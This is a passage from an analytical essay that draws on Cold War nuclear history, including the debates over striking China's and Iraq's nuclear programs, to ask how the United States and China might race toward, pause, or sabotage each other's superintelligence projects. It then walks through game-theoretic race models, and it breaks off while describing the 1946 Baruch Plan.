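Moscow's behavior matters more to a forecast about China, because the Soviet Union was the state that had fallen behind. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Holloway writes that Stalin saw the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a move against his country. Two weeks after Hiroshima he ordered a crash program to build a bomb. He feared that any sign of weakness would invite American pressure, so he adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" and took a hard line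 in talks on the postwar settlement. The bomb made him more cautious about war but less willing to compromise. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union also failed to agree on international control of atomic energy.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, about four years after the first American test and several years before the CIA thought it likely. The bomb was essentially a copy of the American design, which Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project had obtained despite American efforts to keep it secret.

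Stalin neither submitted nor attacked, which supports the view that China would adapt. But he had no practical way to bomb American laboratories, whereas China has missiles and skilled hackers. He also had time, because the American arsenal grew slowly at first and planners on both sides believed that atomic bombs alone could not win a world war. If an American superintelligence could produce decisive weapons within months, China would not have the four years that Stalin had.

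### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

The American government came closer to attacking China's nuclear program than it admitted at the time. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would make the world situation "intolerable", according to his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. A director of the arms control agency recalled Kennedy wondering aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities.

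In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to put pressure on China, from propaganda and blockades to sabotage, air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In a covering memo signed by General Curtis LeMay, they called open military force unrealistic. They expected that if the United States acted alone, China would probably retaliate and the conflict could grow. They suggested that with Soviet cooperation, China could surrender quickly instead.

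In July 1963 Kennedy therefore told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested, and argued that a nuclear China would become more restrained because countries without such weapons shouted the loudest. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down.

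While the White House looked for a way to attack, State Department planner Robert Johnson asked whether an attack was necessary. His study of October 1963 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the real balance of power in Asia, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States. Even intercontinental missiles would not remove "this basic asymmetry", according to a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Johnson expected China to use the bomb mainly to deter attacks and gain prestige. In terms of the rule, he was arguing that *d* was very small.

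Another official, George Rathjens, objected that Johnson had underestimated the threat, because the United States would suffer far more than China from losing two or three of its largest cities. Bundy also thought the State Department was playing down the political effects. Officials who had read the same intelligence reports disagreed about how much a Chinese bomb would matter, as American and Chinese experts now do about superintelligence.

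In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, of possible attacks on China's nuclear plants. He concluded that air strikes would need a great many flights. The United States had no agents in China who could sabotage the plants, and Taiwan could drop a team of 100 men, but they could not destroy a facility completely. Even a successful attack would delay China by only perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with better air defenses. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. Johnson thought covert action was the most politically feasible form of attack, provided the United States could hide its role.

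Despite years of spy flights and satellite photographs, American intelligence was also wrong about the targets. Analysts assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium and mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was in fact enriching uranium at Lanzhou, where Johnson thought the plant was unfinished and perhaps could not be finished. China had already produced its first usable bomb material in January 1964. In late August the CIA predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, but China tested one on October 16. An attack planned around Baotou might have delayed the bomb much less than Washington expected.

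On September 15, President Johnson's advisers had decided they would rather let the test happen than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed. He was also running for reelection as the candidate of peace and did not want a war with China. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more, without success. The United States then relied on deterrence, spying, and trade controls meant to keep advanced products out of the Chinese program. Burr and Richelson conclude that the officials who expected a nuclear China to be cautious were much more accurate than Kennedy and Bundy.

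The studies alone do not explain the outcome. Kennedy never saw Johnson's work, and nobody knows what he would have decided in September 1964. The case also shows that a great power can call a rival's weapon intolerable and later accept it. Similar warnings from Beijing about American AI would deserve attention, but they would not prove that China was going to attack.

### Moscow's question in 1969

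Five years later the Soviet Union considered the same target. In March 1969 Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 50 soldiers. More clashes followed. On August 18 Boris Davydov, a KGB officer posing as a diplomat in Washington, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) includes the record of that conversation.

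American officials disagreed about what the Soviet question meant. The State Department called it a "curiosity" and put the chance of a Soviet attack on China at less than 50%. Its specialists had noted in June that a strike could not permanently remove the Chinese military threat. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". One member of his staff thought a limited war might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons, while outside experts warned that it could destabilize Asia and Europe.

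Burr leaves open whether Davydov was testing reactions to a real plan, trying to frighten China, or both. According to a Chinese account described in the South China Morning Post's *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack*, Nixon prevented an attack. American officials did want to avoid appearing to help Moscow, but the documents do not establish that the Soviet leadership had decided to strike.

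China took the danger seriously. Its premier, Zhou Enlai, reportedly said that China would answer a Soviet attack with a war that would "know no boundaries". China also continued its nuclear program and held its first underground test on September 22 (U.S. State Department, *Editorial Note* on that month's nuclear tests). The threats may have helped bring Beijing into border talks with Moscow in October, but China kept its weapons and sought better relations with the United States.

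Of these Cold War episodes, this one comes closest to a threat against a nuclear-armed rival's most valuable project. The Soviet Union did not attack, even though its arsenal was vastly larger than China's. China's small deterrent may have made an attack riskier, as may the prospect of a land war with an enormous army. China today may learn more from the effects of the Soviet threats. Moscow got negotiations without attacking a nuclear site, but it also pushed China toward the United States, Moscow's main enemy. Chinese threats against American data centers could likewise lead Washington to negotiate or unite its allies behind a faster project.

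### Attacks on Iraq and Iran

Israel did attack in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin regarded an Iraqi bomb as a threat to Israel's existence. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was fighting a war with Iran, so it could do little to retaliate. In the terms of the rule, *d* looked high to Israel and *k* looked low. The political scientist Jack Levy observes that a shift in power, even a limited one, is most likely to provoke a preventive attack when it crosses an important military threshold, and that the nuclear threshold is the clearest example. He also cites Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian facility.

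Scholars still dispute what Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor achieved. Its defenders point out that Iraq had no bomb ten years later. Critics reply that Osirak was poorly suited to making bomb material, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to misuse. After the attack, Saddam Hussein began a larger, secret program based on enriched uranium, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. If the critics are right, the attack led Iraq to replace a visible project with a more determined, better hidden one. Dan Reiter, whose monograph for the US Army weighs preventive attacks against diplomacy and deterrence, is among these critics.

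For a long time, American presidents were more reluctant. The Foreign Service Journal (2007) notes that they repeatedly considered preventive war and decided against it, with the 2003 invasion of Iraq as the major exception. In the 1990s, for example, President Clinton considered attacking North Korea's nuclear facilities, but North Korea could have shelled Seoul in response. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

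Iran has faced the longest campaign against its nuclear program. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 of its uranium centrifuges. Experts generally attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, and Hendrycks and his coauthors use it as a precedent for sabotaging AI. Iran replaced the machines and within a few years had installed many more. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several of the program's scientists. The United States then struck three sites, including an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. American estimates of the resulting delay ranged from a few months to two years, and international inspectors could no longer account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. The conflict continued into 2026, when Iran hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

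Iran still had no bomb when the 2025 strikes began, so sabotage and pressure may have helped. But the attackers had to repeat their attacks, and each one carried new risks. Sabotaging a rival's AI program would probably also take repeated attacks, with new risks each time. If each attack had a 5% chance of causing a nuclear war, ten attacks would have about a 40% chance. Beijing may accept the risk of a single cyberattack, but a campaign that had to continue until the United States gave up would be much more dangerous.

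Covert attacks do not stay anonymous forever. Stuxnet was a more practical version of Kennedy's anonymous airplane, and outsiders soon worked out that the United States and Israel had probably sent it. Iran was too weak to respond on a scale that threatened either country's survival, but the United States would be strong enough to threaten an attacker's survival if it were the target.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear facilities from 1941 to 2000, including attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. They found that governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country if they had fought it before, if its foreign policy interests conflicted with theirs, or if its government was highly autocratic. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and have conflicting interests now. But the targets Fuhrmann and Kreps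 studied did not have nuclear weapons, and the findings may not apply to countries that do.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In every case described here where a state bombed a nuclear program, the target had no nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the risk of retaliation holds leaders back. But none of these cases shows what a government would do if it expected subjugation and could prevent it only by attacking a nuclear power. Israel feared for its existence, but the harm it risked by attacking was bearable. Washington decided in 1964 that it could live with the Chinese bomb. Stalin may have been more afraid, but he could not have destroyed the American program.

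China might one day face both a very high *d* and a very high *k*. The rule gives no general answer then, because the result depends on how the two compare and on how likely sabotage is to work.

Delaying a rival is also worth more in AI. In 1964, American officials did not think it worthwhile to delay China's bomb by four or five years, partly because China would still get it eventually. In AI, delaying American developers by even six months could cancel most of their lead, unless Chinese developers were relying on the delayed models. This is the strongest reason to think that the temptation to sabotage is greater than the nuclear record suggests.

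Governments could also agree on what counted as a nuclear weapons state. China's test in October 1964 was unmistakable, and after it even an enthusiast for preventive war had to admit that prevention had failed. AI has no equivalent test, and progress toward superintelligence is much harder to measure than a stock of uranium. Levy's observation about thresholds suggests that gradual progress might not provoke an attack. But Debs and Monteiro's argument suggests that uncertainty can lead a government to attack a project less dangerous than it fears. The mistake over Baotou is discouraging because training runs are much harder to tell apart than a uranium plant and a plutonium reactor.

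Osirak and Iran's enrichment plants also had civilian uses, but few people depended directly on them. American data centers run services for banks, hospitals and millions of businesses, including some in countries that China wants as partners. A large attack would harm them immediately, and many foreign governments would see it as an assault on the world economy. These consequences would deter a large attack more than a narrow one that corrupts a training run and leaves everything else working.

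Private ownership of AI companies makes American intentions harder to read. Stalin signed a decree to start his bomb program, and Mao authorized China's in January 1955. A spy who obtained a record of either decision would have learned what the government meant to do. An American company could go from ordinary AI research to an intelligence explosion without any order from the president. Chinese spies in Washington might then find no plan for dominance, either because the government did not seek it or because it had yet to decide how to use what the company had built.

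The cases also suggest that an attack is most likely when the two countries are already fighting. President Johnson's advisers ruled out an unprovoked strike on China's nuclear sites but kept the option open in case the United States and China were already at war. In November 1964 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that the sites would be worth hitting if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. Iran struck American data centers during an existing conflict. If China ever attacks American AI, it may do so during a war over Taiwan, when the extra risk would seem smaller and Beijing would no longer have to justify starting a war over AI.

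## What game theory says about racing and restraint

The nuclear record does not settle how China would respond to an American lead, so some researchers study the question with hypothetical games. In these games, two countries each choose between racing and restraint, and the researchers assign a number to how much each country values each outcome. Nobody has measured these numbers, but writing them down forces people to state their assumptions. Much of the disagreement between those who expect a race and those who expect restraint is about a few assumptions.

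### From a trust dilemma to a prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists often call the trust dilemma a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives it these payoffs, with the American one first in each cell if the players are the United States and China:

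| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

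To turn this into a prisoner's dilemma, raise the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 4 and leave everything else as it was:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is now better whatever the other side does. Both countries race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3.

A race between two states is a prisoner's dilemma if each gains more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, and a trust dilemma if each gains more from mutual restraint. Anything that makes winning alone less valuable, such as a high chance of losing control of the system, pushes the game toward a trust dilemma.

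A trust dilemma can still be hard to escape. If the payoff for racing alone is 2, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If the payoff is 2.9, it would have to be 91% sure. Governments are rarely that sure of each other, so such a trust dilemma would look much like a prisoner's dilemma in practice.

### The first race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the original model of a race to superintelligence in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams of varying ability compete, and each chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The team with the highest ability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system does no harm. If it does cause harm, every team loses everything.

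In a race between two bitter enemies, each gets nothing if the other wins, and each has an ability somewhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own ability or its rival's, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both abilities are public, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead and still stay ahead of a rival that ignores safety. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67%. If the two abilities turn out to be equal, both sides abandon safety altogether.

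Knowing more can therefore make a race more dangerous, which complicates the case for having the United States and China reassure each other by opening their laboratories. But in this example, telling each team only its own ability raises the average danger just as much as telling it about its rivals too.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager revised the result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In the original model, the slightest advantage decides the race. They added luck, so a small lead only somewhat improves a team's chance of winning. A team that learns the race is close still takes more risks, but a team that learns it is far ahead or far behind takes fewer, because extra risk would hardly change the outcome. They found that this information does more harm than good only in highly decisive races, where a small lead almost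 guarantees victory.

The value of openness between Washington and Beijing about their AI progress depends on how much a lead of a few months matters. While AI improves gradually, a government that learns its rival is seven months behind can relax a little. During an intelligence explosion, when a small lead might be decisive, learning that they were nearly even could lead both governments to drop their precautions.

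### When restraint becomes stable

Armstrong and his coauthors looked mainly at how much safety the teams would choose. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, ask when two countries could agree not to rush. Each country develops AGI at either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them gets there first. The report describes the choice with four quantities:

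- *A* is the payoff to the country that reaches AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It is below 50%, and two countries at the same pace have equal chances.
- *c* is a cost that both countries pay if either of them accelerates. It covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

A country that accelerates while its rival does not gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) in expected winnings but loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

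Suppose that the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and a cautious country has a 30% chance against one that accelerates. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The American payoffs are:

| | China at baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States at baseline** | 60 | 44 − *c* |
| **United States accelerates** | 76 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If China stays at the baseline, the United States gets a payoff of 60 by doing the same. Accelerating instead yields 66 if the disaster penalty is 10 but only 46 if it is 30, so with the higher penalty the United States should stay at the baseline too.

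In the right-hand column, where China accelerates, the United States gets 60 − *c* by accelerating and 44 − *c* by holding back, so it should accelerate however terrible the disaster. It bears *c* either way because China's acceleration alone imposes it in full. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two reckless projects might be more dangerous than one. If American acceleration added more than 16 to *c*, the United States should hold back even when China accelerates.

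With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if the chance that China does so is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by the harm from disaster, or 16/*c*. That chance must exceed 80% if *c* is 20, 53% if *c* is 30, and only 10% if *c* is 160. Restraint requires less trust when the disaster would be worse, but it always requires some. Katzke and Futerman's claim that the race is a trust dilemma amounts to saying that *c* is very large.

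Real countries can also change course, so Abraham and colleagues let the game repeat until AGI arrives. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if it catches the other accelerating. Suppose ordinary AI products earn the same at either pace in the meantime. A country that cheats gains 16 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it makes the disaster cost certain. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a cost above 1.6 deters cheating. If the chance is 80%, the cost has to be above 12.8.

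With a cost of 10, an agreement could therefore hold while AGI was far off and fail once it was close. The report assumes that the chance of AGI arriving is the same in every round, and real governments that saw the breakdown coming might not hold back even in the early years. They could improve their prospects by detecting violations faster, since a round is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating and respond, and a shorter round leaves less chance that AGI arrives first.

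Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks. They grant that a country might do better by coming second and learning from the leader, and that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about inventing it. In their model, this fast follower's view would mean that *B* is larger than *A* for China, so China would have no reason to accelerate even if the United States did. That would do little to reassure Washington unless Washington believed it, and the United States could still be tempted to race for its own reasons.

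*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, includes sabotage as an option. In its simplest game, the American and Chinese economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other chooses, so both do. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary, but in this game rational states choose it.

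Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only once he adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. Repetition thus hurts restraint in his game, though it can help in the one Abraham's team uses. Game theory allows both results, because repetition helps when a cheater faces punishment later but can hurt when an early advantage lets the cheater escape it.

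### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals, but the United States is ahead. Roussel and colleagues include the gap, which lets them ask whether the leader and the follower would accept the same pause. Their model has six main quantities:

- *s* is the level of safety. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.
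- *Δ* is the capability gap between the leader and the follower. It is 0 when they are equal.
- *σ* is technological uncertainty. When it is low, a small gap nearly decides the race.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. It is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if the loser does just as well.
- *C* is the cost of a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*.
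- *P* is the leader's chance of winning when both countries race or both pause. It equals 1/(1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)).

Racing while a rival pauses has the same effect as adding 1 − *s*, or 0.15, to a country's capability. When *σ* is 0.1, this multiplies the racer's odds of winning by a factor *m* of about 4.48. In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal rivals, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. If China pauses, the United States can raise its chance of a safe win from 50% to 69.5% by racing, but it also creates a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. The risk outweighs the gain if a catastrophe is more than 19.5/12.3, or about 1.59, times as bad as a safe win is good. Two equal rivals can then sustain a mutual pause.

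If China races, pausing is much harder for the United States to justify. Pausing cuts the American chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18.2%, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12.3%, because China will probably win anyway. The United States should still pause only if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than about 8.86.

The general conditions are short. If *R* is the rival's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, a country should pause:

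- alongside a pausing rival if *C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − 1/*m*) × *R* − 1
- against a racing rival if *C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (*m* − 1) × *R* − 1

With the values above, these reduce to about 5.18*R* − 1 and 19.73*R* − 1. Three different gaps give the following results:

| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning | Leader joins a pause above | Follower joins a pause above | Leader pauses alone above | Follower pauses alone above |
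|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 | 13.42 |
| 0.3 | 95% | Any cost | 3.93 | Any cost | 17.79 |

At a gap of 0.1, the leader will accept a mutual pause once the cost of a catastrophe reaches 0.39, because it expects to win the safe contest. The follower will accept one only once the cost reaches 2.79. Between those two figures, the leader would like a mutual pause, but the follower races, so the leader races too. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Preemption". From 2.79 to 4.31, the countries are in a trust dilemma. Above 4.31, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then does best by pausing as well.

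At a gap of 0.3, the leader pauses even if a catastrophe does it no harm beyond losing the contest. Against a racing follower, it has an 82% chance of a safe win if it pauses and 81% if it races. But the follower still races when the extra harm from a catastrophe is anywhere from 0 to 3.93, because racing raises its chance of a safe win from about 5% to 15.5%. The paper's name for this is "Subversion". Above 3.93, both countries pause without having to trust each other.

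A lead therefore has two opposite effects. It raises how bad the follower must think catastrophe would be before it will join a pause, from 1.59 to 2.79 and then to 3.93. But it also narrows the range in which trust matters, and at a gap of 0.3 that range disappears. For someone who wants a pause, the main worry is a follower that thinks catastrophe would be only moderately bad.

When two countries are equally matched, the trust each needs in order to pause falls quickly as extinction is judged to be worse. If both governments think extinction is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, each country should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that the other will. The threshold is 48% if they think it is three times as bad, and 20% if they think it is five times as bad. At five times, even modest confidence in inspections could be enough. A country should pause whatever the other does if it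 thinks extinction is 8.86 times as bad, but a workable agreement would need a much lower ratio than that.

The capability gap has no natural unit, but it can be compared with the 0.15 that a country gains by racing. The present American lead of about seven months can therefore put the two countries in very different games, depending on how many months racing would gain. If racing would gain China 3.5 months, the lead would be twice that, a gap of 0.3, and China would still be behind after racing. If racing would gain China 10.5 months, the lead would correspond to a gap of 0.1, and China would overtake a pausing United States.

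Lower stakes and more luck both make restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, so that *W* is 0.7, equal rivals can sustain a pause once the cost reaches 0.81, rather than 1.59. If *σ* is 0.2, they can do so at 0.76, and above 2.16 each country pauses regardless of what the other does. Roussel and colleagues interpret *σ* partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two countries always wins, so *σ* measures doubt about which one.

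All these thresholds apply to a pause that still ends in a safe victory for one side, not to a lasting ban on superintelligence. The model also leaves out attacks. At a gap of 0.3, the follower chooses between a 5% and a 15.5% chance of a safe victory, so it might prefer sabotage if it had the option. The leader can relax only because the follower's sole way to interfere is to build faster. Adding the rule for preventive attacks could make a large lead much less comfortable for the leader.

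Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite American polls, warnings signed by leading researchers, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This is reasonable evidence that concern has spread, but *C* measures how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. Someone can come to think disaster more likely and still consider Chinese or American domination almost as bad. American polls are also weak evidence of the value of *C* in Beijing, and the follower's value matters more for a pause.

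### When a worse disaster does not deter

In the models so far, a government that fears catastrophe enough will hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of extinction might not slow a race that is already under way. David Tan, a finance scholar, models the moment when a country could release AGI but has not yet made it safe. His argument needs five quantities:

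- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *π* is the probability that it is safe.
- *D* is the cost of a disaster to each country.
- *I* is the cost of deploying the system.
- *S* is the share of the value that goes to the country that comes second.

The country that deploys first expects (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. The country that comes second expects *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large *D* may be.

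Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, a disaster costs 100, and the winner takes everything. A country will deploy if a safe AGI is worth more than 20, but it expects to gain from deploying only if a safe AGI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". At a value of 60, for instance, a country expects to lose 30 by deploying and 50 by letting its rival deploy, so it deploys. If a disaster costs 1,000, the expected losses become 480 and 500, so the country still deploys, and the suicide region runs from 20 to 1,020.

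The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same argument for a general audience. Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. The prospect of a more destructive nuclear war therefore makes a first strike less attractive, but in his model the prospect of a worse AI disaster does not discourage racing.

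Tan's result depends on his assumption that if a country waits, its rival will deploy a system that is just as dangerous, so waiting provides no protection. If there is some chance that both countries wait, a worse disaster does deter deployment. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys anyway, and suppose that neither country gains or loses anything if both hold back. In the example where AGI is worth 60, the expected loss is 50*r* from waiting and 30 from deploying, so waiting is better if *r* is below 60%. If a disaster would instead cause a loss of 1,000, that threshold rises to 96%.

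This is the same calculation as in the RAND model. There, the trust a country needs equals the gain from accelerating divided by the cost of disaster. Here, it equals the gain from going first (20) divided by the expected cost of a disaster (50 or 500), which gives 40% or 4%. Tan leaves no room for trust because he assumes the race has already begun. He says Abraham and colleagues describe an earlier stage, when countries can still choose. His argument corresponds to the right-hand column of their table, in which the rival has already accelerated.

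In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the prospect of a big enough catastrophe can deter a country from racing even when its rival is certain to race, because a cautious country still has some chance of winning (18% if the two are equal) and making the outcome safe. In Tan's game, a country that waits always loses. The dispute therefore depends on whether the rival might hold back and, if it does not, whether one country's caution can still reduce the danger.

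The assumption that both systems are equally dangerous also matters. If a country thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, a disaster with a harm of 100 adds 10 to the value of going first, and a harm of 1,000 adds 100. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and he sees it in the reasoning of American AI companies that justify racing by their own concern for safety. If each country thinks its own AGI is safer, the fear of disaster makes both race faster.

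Tan's most relevant remedy is to share the prize. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, promising the second country about 45% of the value would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two countries combined. If the shares were equal, going first would bring no advantage. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence might fall well short of this, because it leaves the military advantage with the United States. A nuclear deterrent could have some of the same effect without any promise, because it would let the losing country keep its independence. If that were worth 30% of the prize, a country would deploy only when AGI was worth more than 50, up from 20.

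His other remedy is a fine for deploying a system without a safety certificate. A fine could work for companies under one government, but the United States and China have no common authority to collect it.

Tan expects inspections to calm the race while both countries are far from AGI, but to set off a sprint when one gets close. This resembles the race models in which teams become reckless when they learn that the contest is close. He also doubts that a limited AI accident would slow the race, because it would mainly raise *D*. But if governments are unsure whether their rivals will race, a higher *D* means they need less trust in each other to hold back. An accident could also persuade each government that the other had become more cautious, unless each blamed the other for it.

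### What would have to be measured

The most important number, and the hardest to find, is how much worse each government thinks a catastrophe would be than defeat. Officials' speeches are a poor guide, because officials can warn about extinction without giving anything up. Their choices are more informative. A government that delayed a powerful system for three months to test it, while its rival was only a few months behind, would show that it cared a lot about avoiding disaster. Researchers could also put officials through crisis exercises and vary the risk of extinction to see when they stop racing. They would need separate estimates for Washington and Beijing, because at a gap of 0.1 a catastrophe must be about seven times as bad for the follower to join a pause as for the leader to join one.

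Roussel and colleagues base their 15% estimate of the danger that racing adds on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those surveys asked about the overall danger from advanced AI, but the games depend on how much more dangerous hurried development is than careful development. If racing added only five percentage points of risk and a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, equal rivals would need a catastrophe cost of 2.93 to sustain a pause, nearly twice the original figure. Researchers would also have to find out whether a second reckless project adds to the danger of the first, because that determines whether caution makes sense against a rival that is already racing.

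The speed gained by racing is easier to estimate. AI companies know how long their safety tests delay a release and how much computing power they spend on safety instead of capabilities. Analysts could use that information to work out whether China could close a seven-month gap by cutting back on safety while the United States did not. The model by Roussel and colleagues ties this gain to the added risk, but real safety measures may greatly reduce the danger and take very little time, or the reverse.

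The value of winning depends partly on whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser. It also depends on how quickly the loser could copy the winner's system. Researchers could estimate this by recording how long each new American capability takes to appear in Chinese models.

How much the United States and China trust each other is partly a matter of judgment, but they could test how long it takes to catch a violation. Each could try to hide a training run from the other's inspectors and record how long the inspectors took to find it. If the inspectors needed seven months, the length of the American lead, the United States could lose its whole lead before it learned that China had cheated, while American cheating could set China back by at most another seven months before China found out.

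## What nuclear arms control shows about accepting limits

In the race models, restraint depends on trust and on how quickly each side can catch the other cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union faced both problems for more than 40 years and still signed several treaties. Their negotiations began with an offer the United States made in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. That offer is the closest precedent in nuclear history for the one Aschenbrenner wants Washington to make to Beijing.

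### The American offer of 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal oversaw the first American plan, drafted by consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published that March, called it unrealistic to rely on a simple agreement to outlaw atomic weapons, even one backed by inspections.

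A 1972 congressional study on GovInfo sets out reasons for doubting that inspection could control nuclear weapons. The same processes make fuel for power stations and material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners intended. Inspection would take many experts, and good scientists would not want to be policemen. Countries that suspected each other would also be tempted to start secret programs.

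The consultants wanted to remove the need to judge intentions. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else who mined uranium or operated such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose. Countries could still run research reactors and power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was supposedly useless for bombs, though 25 years later nobody had shown that denaturing worked. The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country could gain much by seizing those on its own soil. The consultants estimated that a country that seized them would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, and other countries could go to war in the meantime.

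Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the official American version of the plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but was less insistent that it own the mines. His main addition was a proposal for penalties for violators that no great power could veto. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's archive, the earlier plan had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

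Five days later Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks. By 1947 the two positions were these:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | International control of uranium and thorium | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
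| **When American bombs go** | After controls and penalties are working | Within three months of the ban |
| **Dangerous plants** | The Authority runs them | Each country runs its own |
| **Inspection** | Free access to every country | Periodic visits to declared sites |
| **Punishment** | No veto | Security Council decides, with a veto |

### Who goes first

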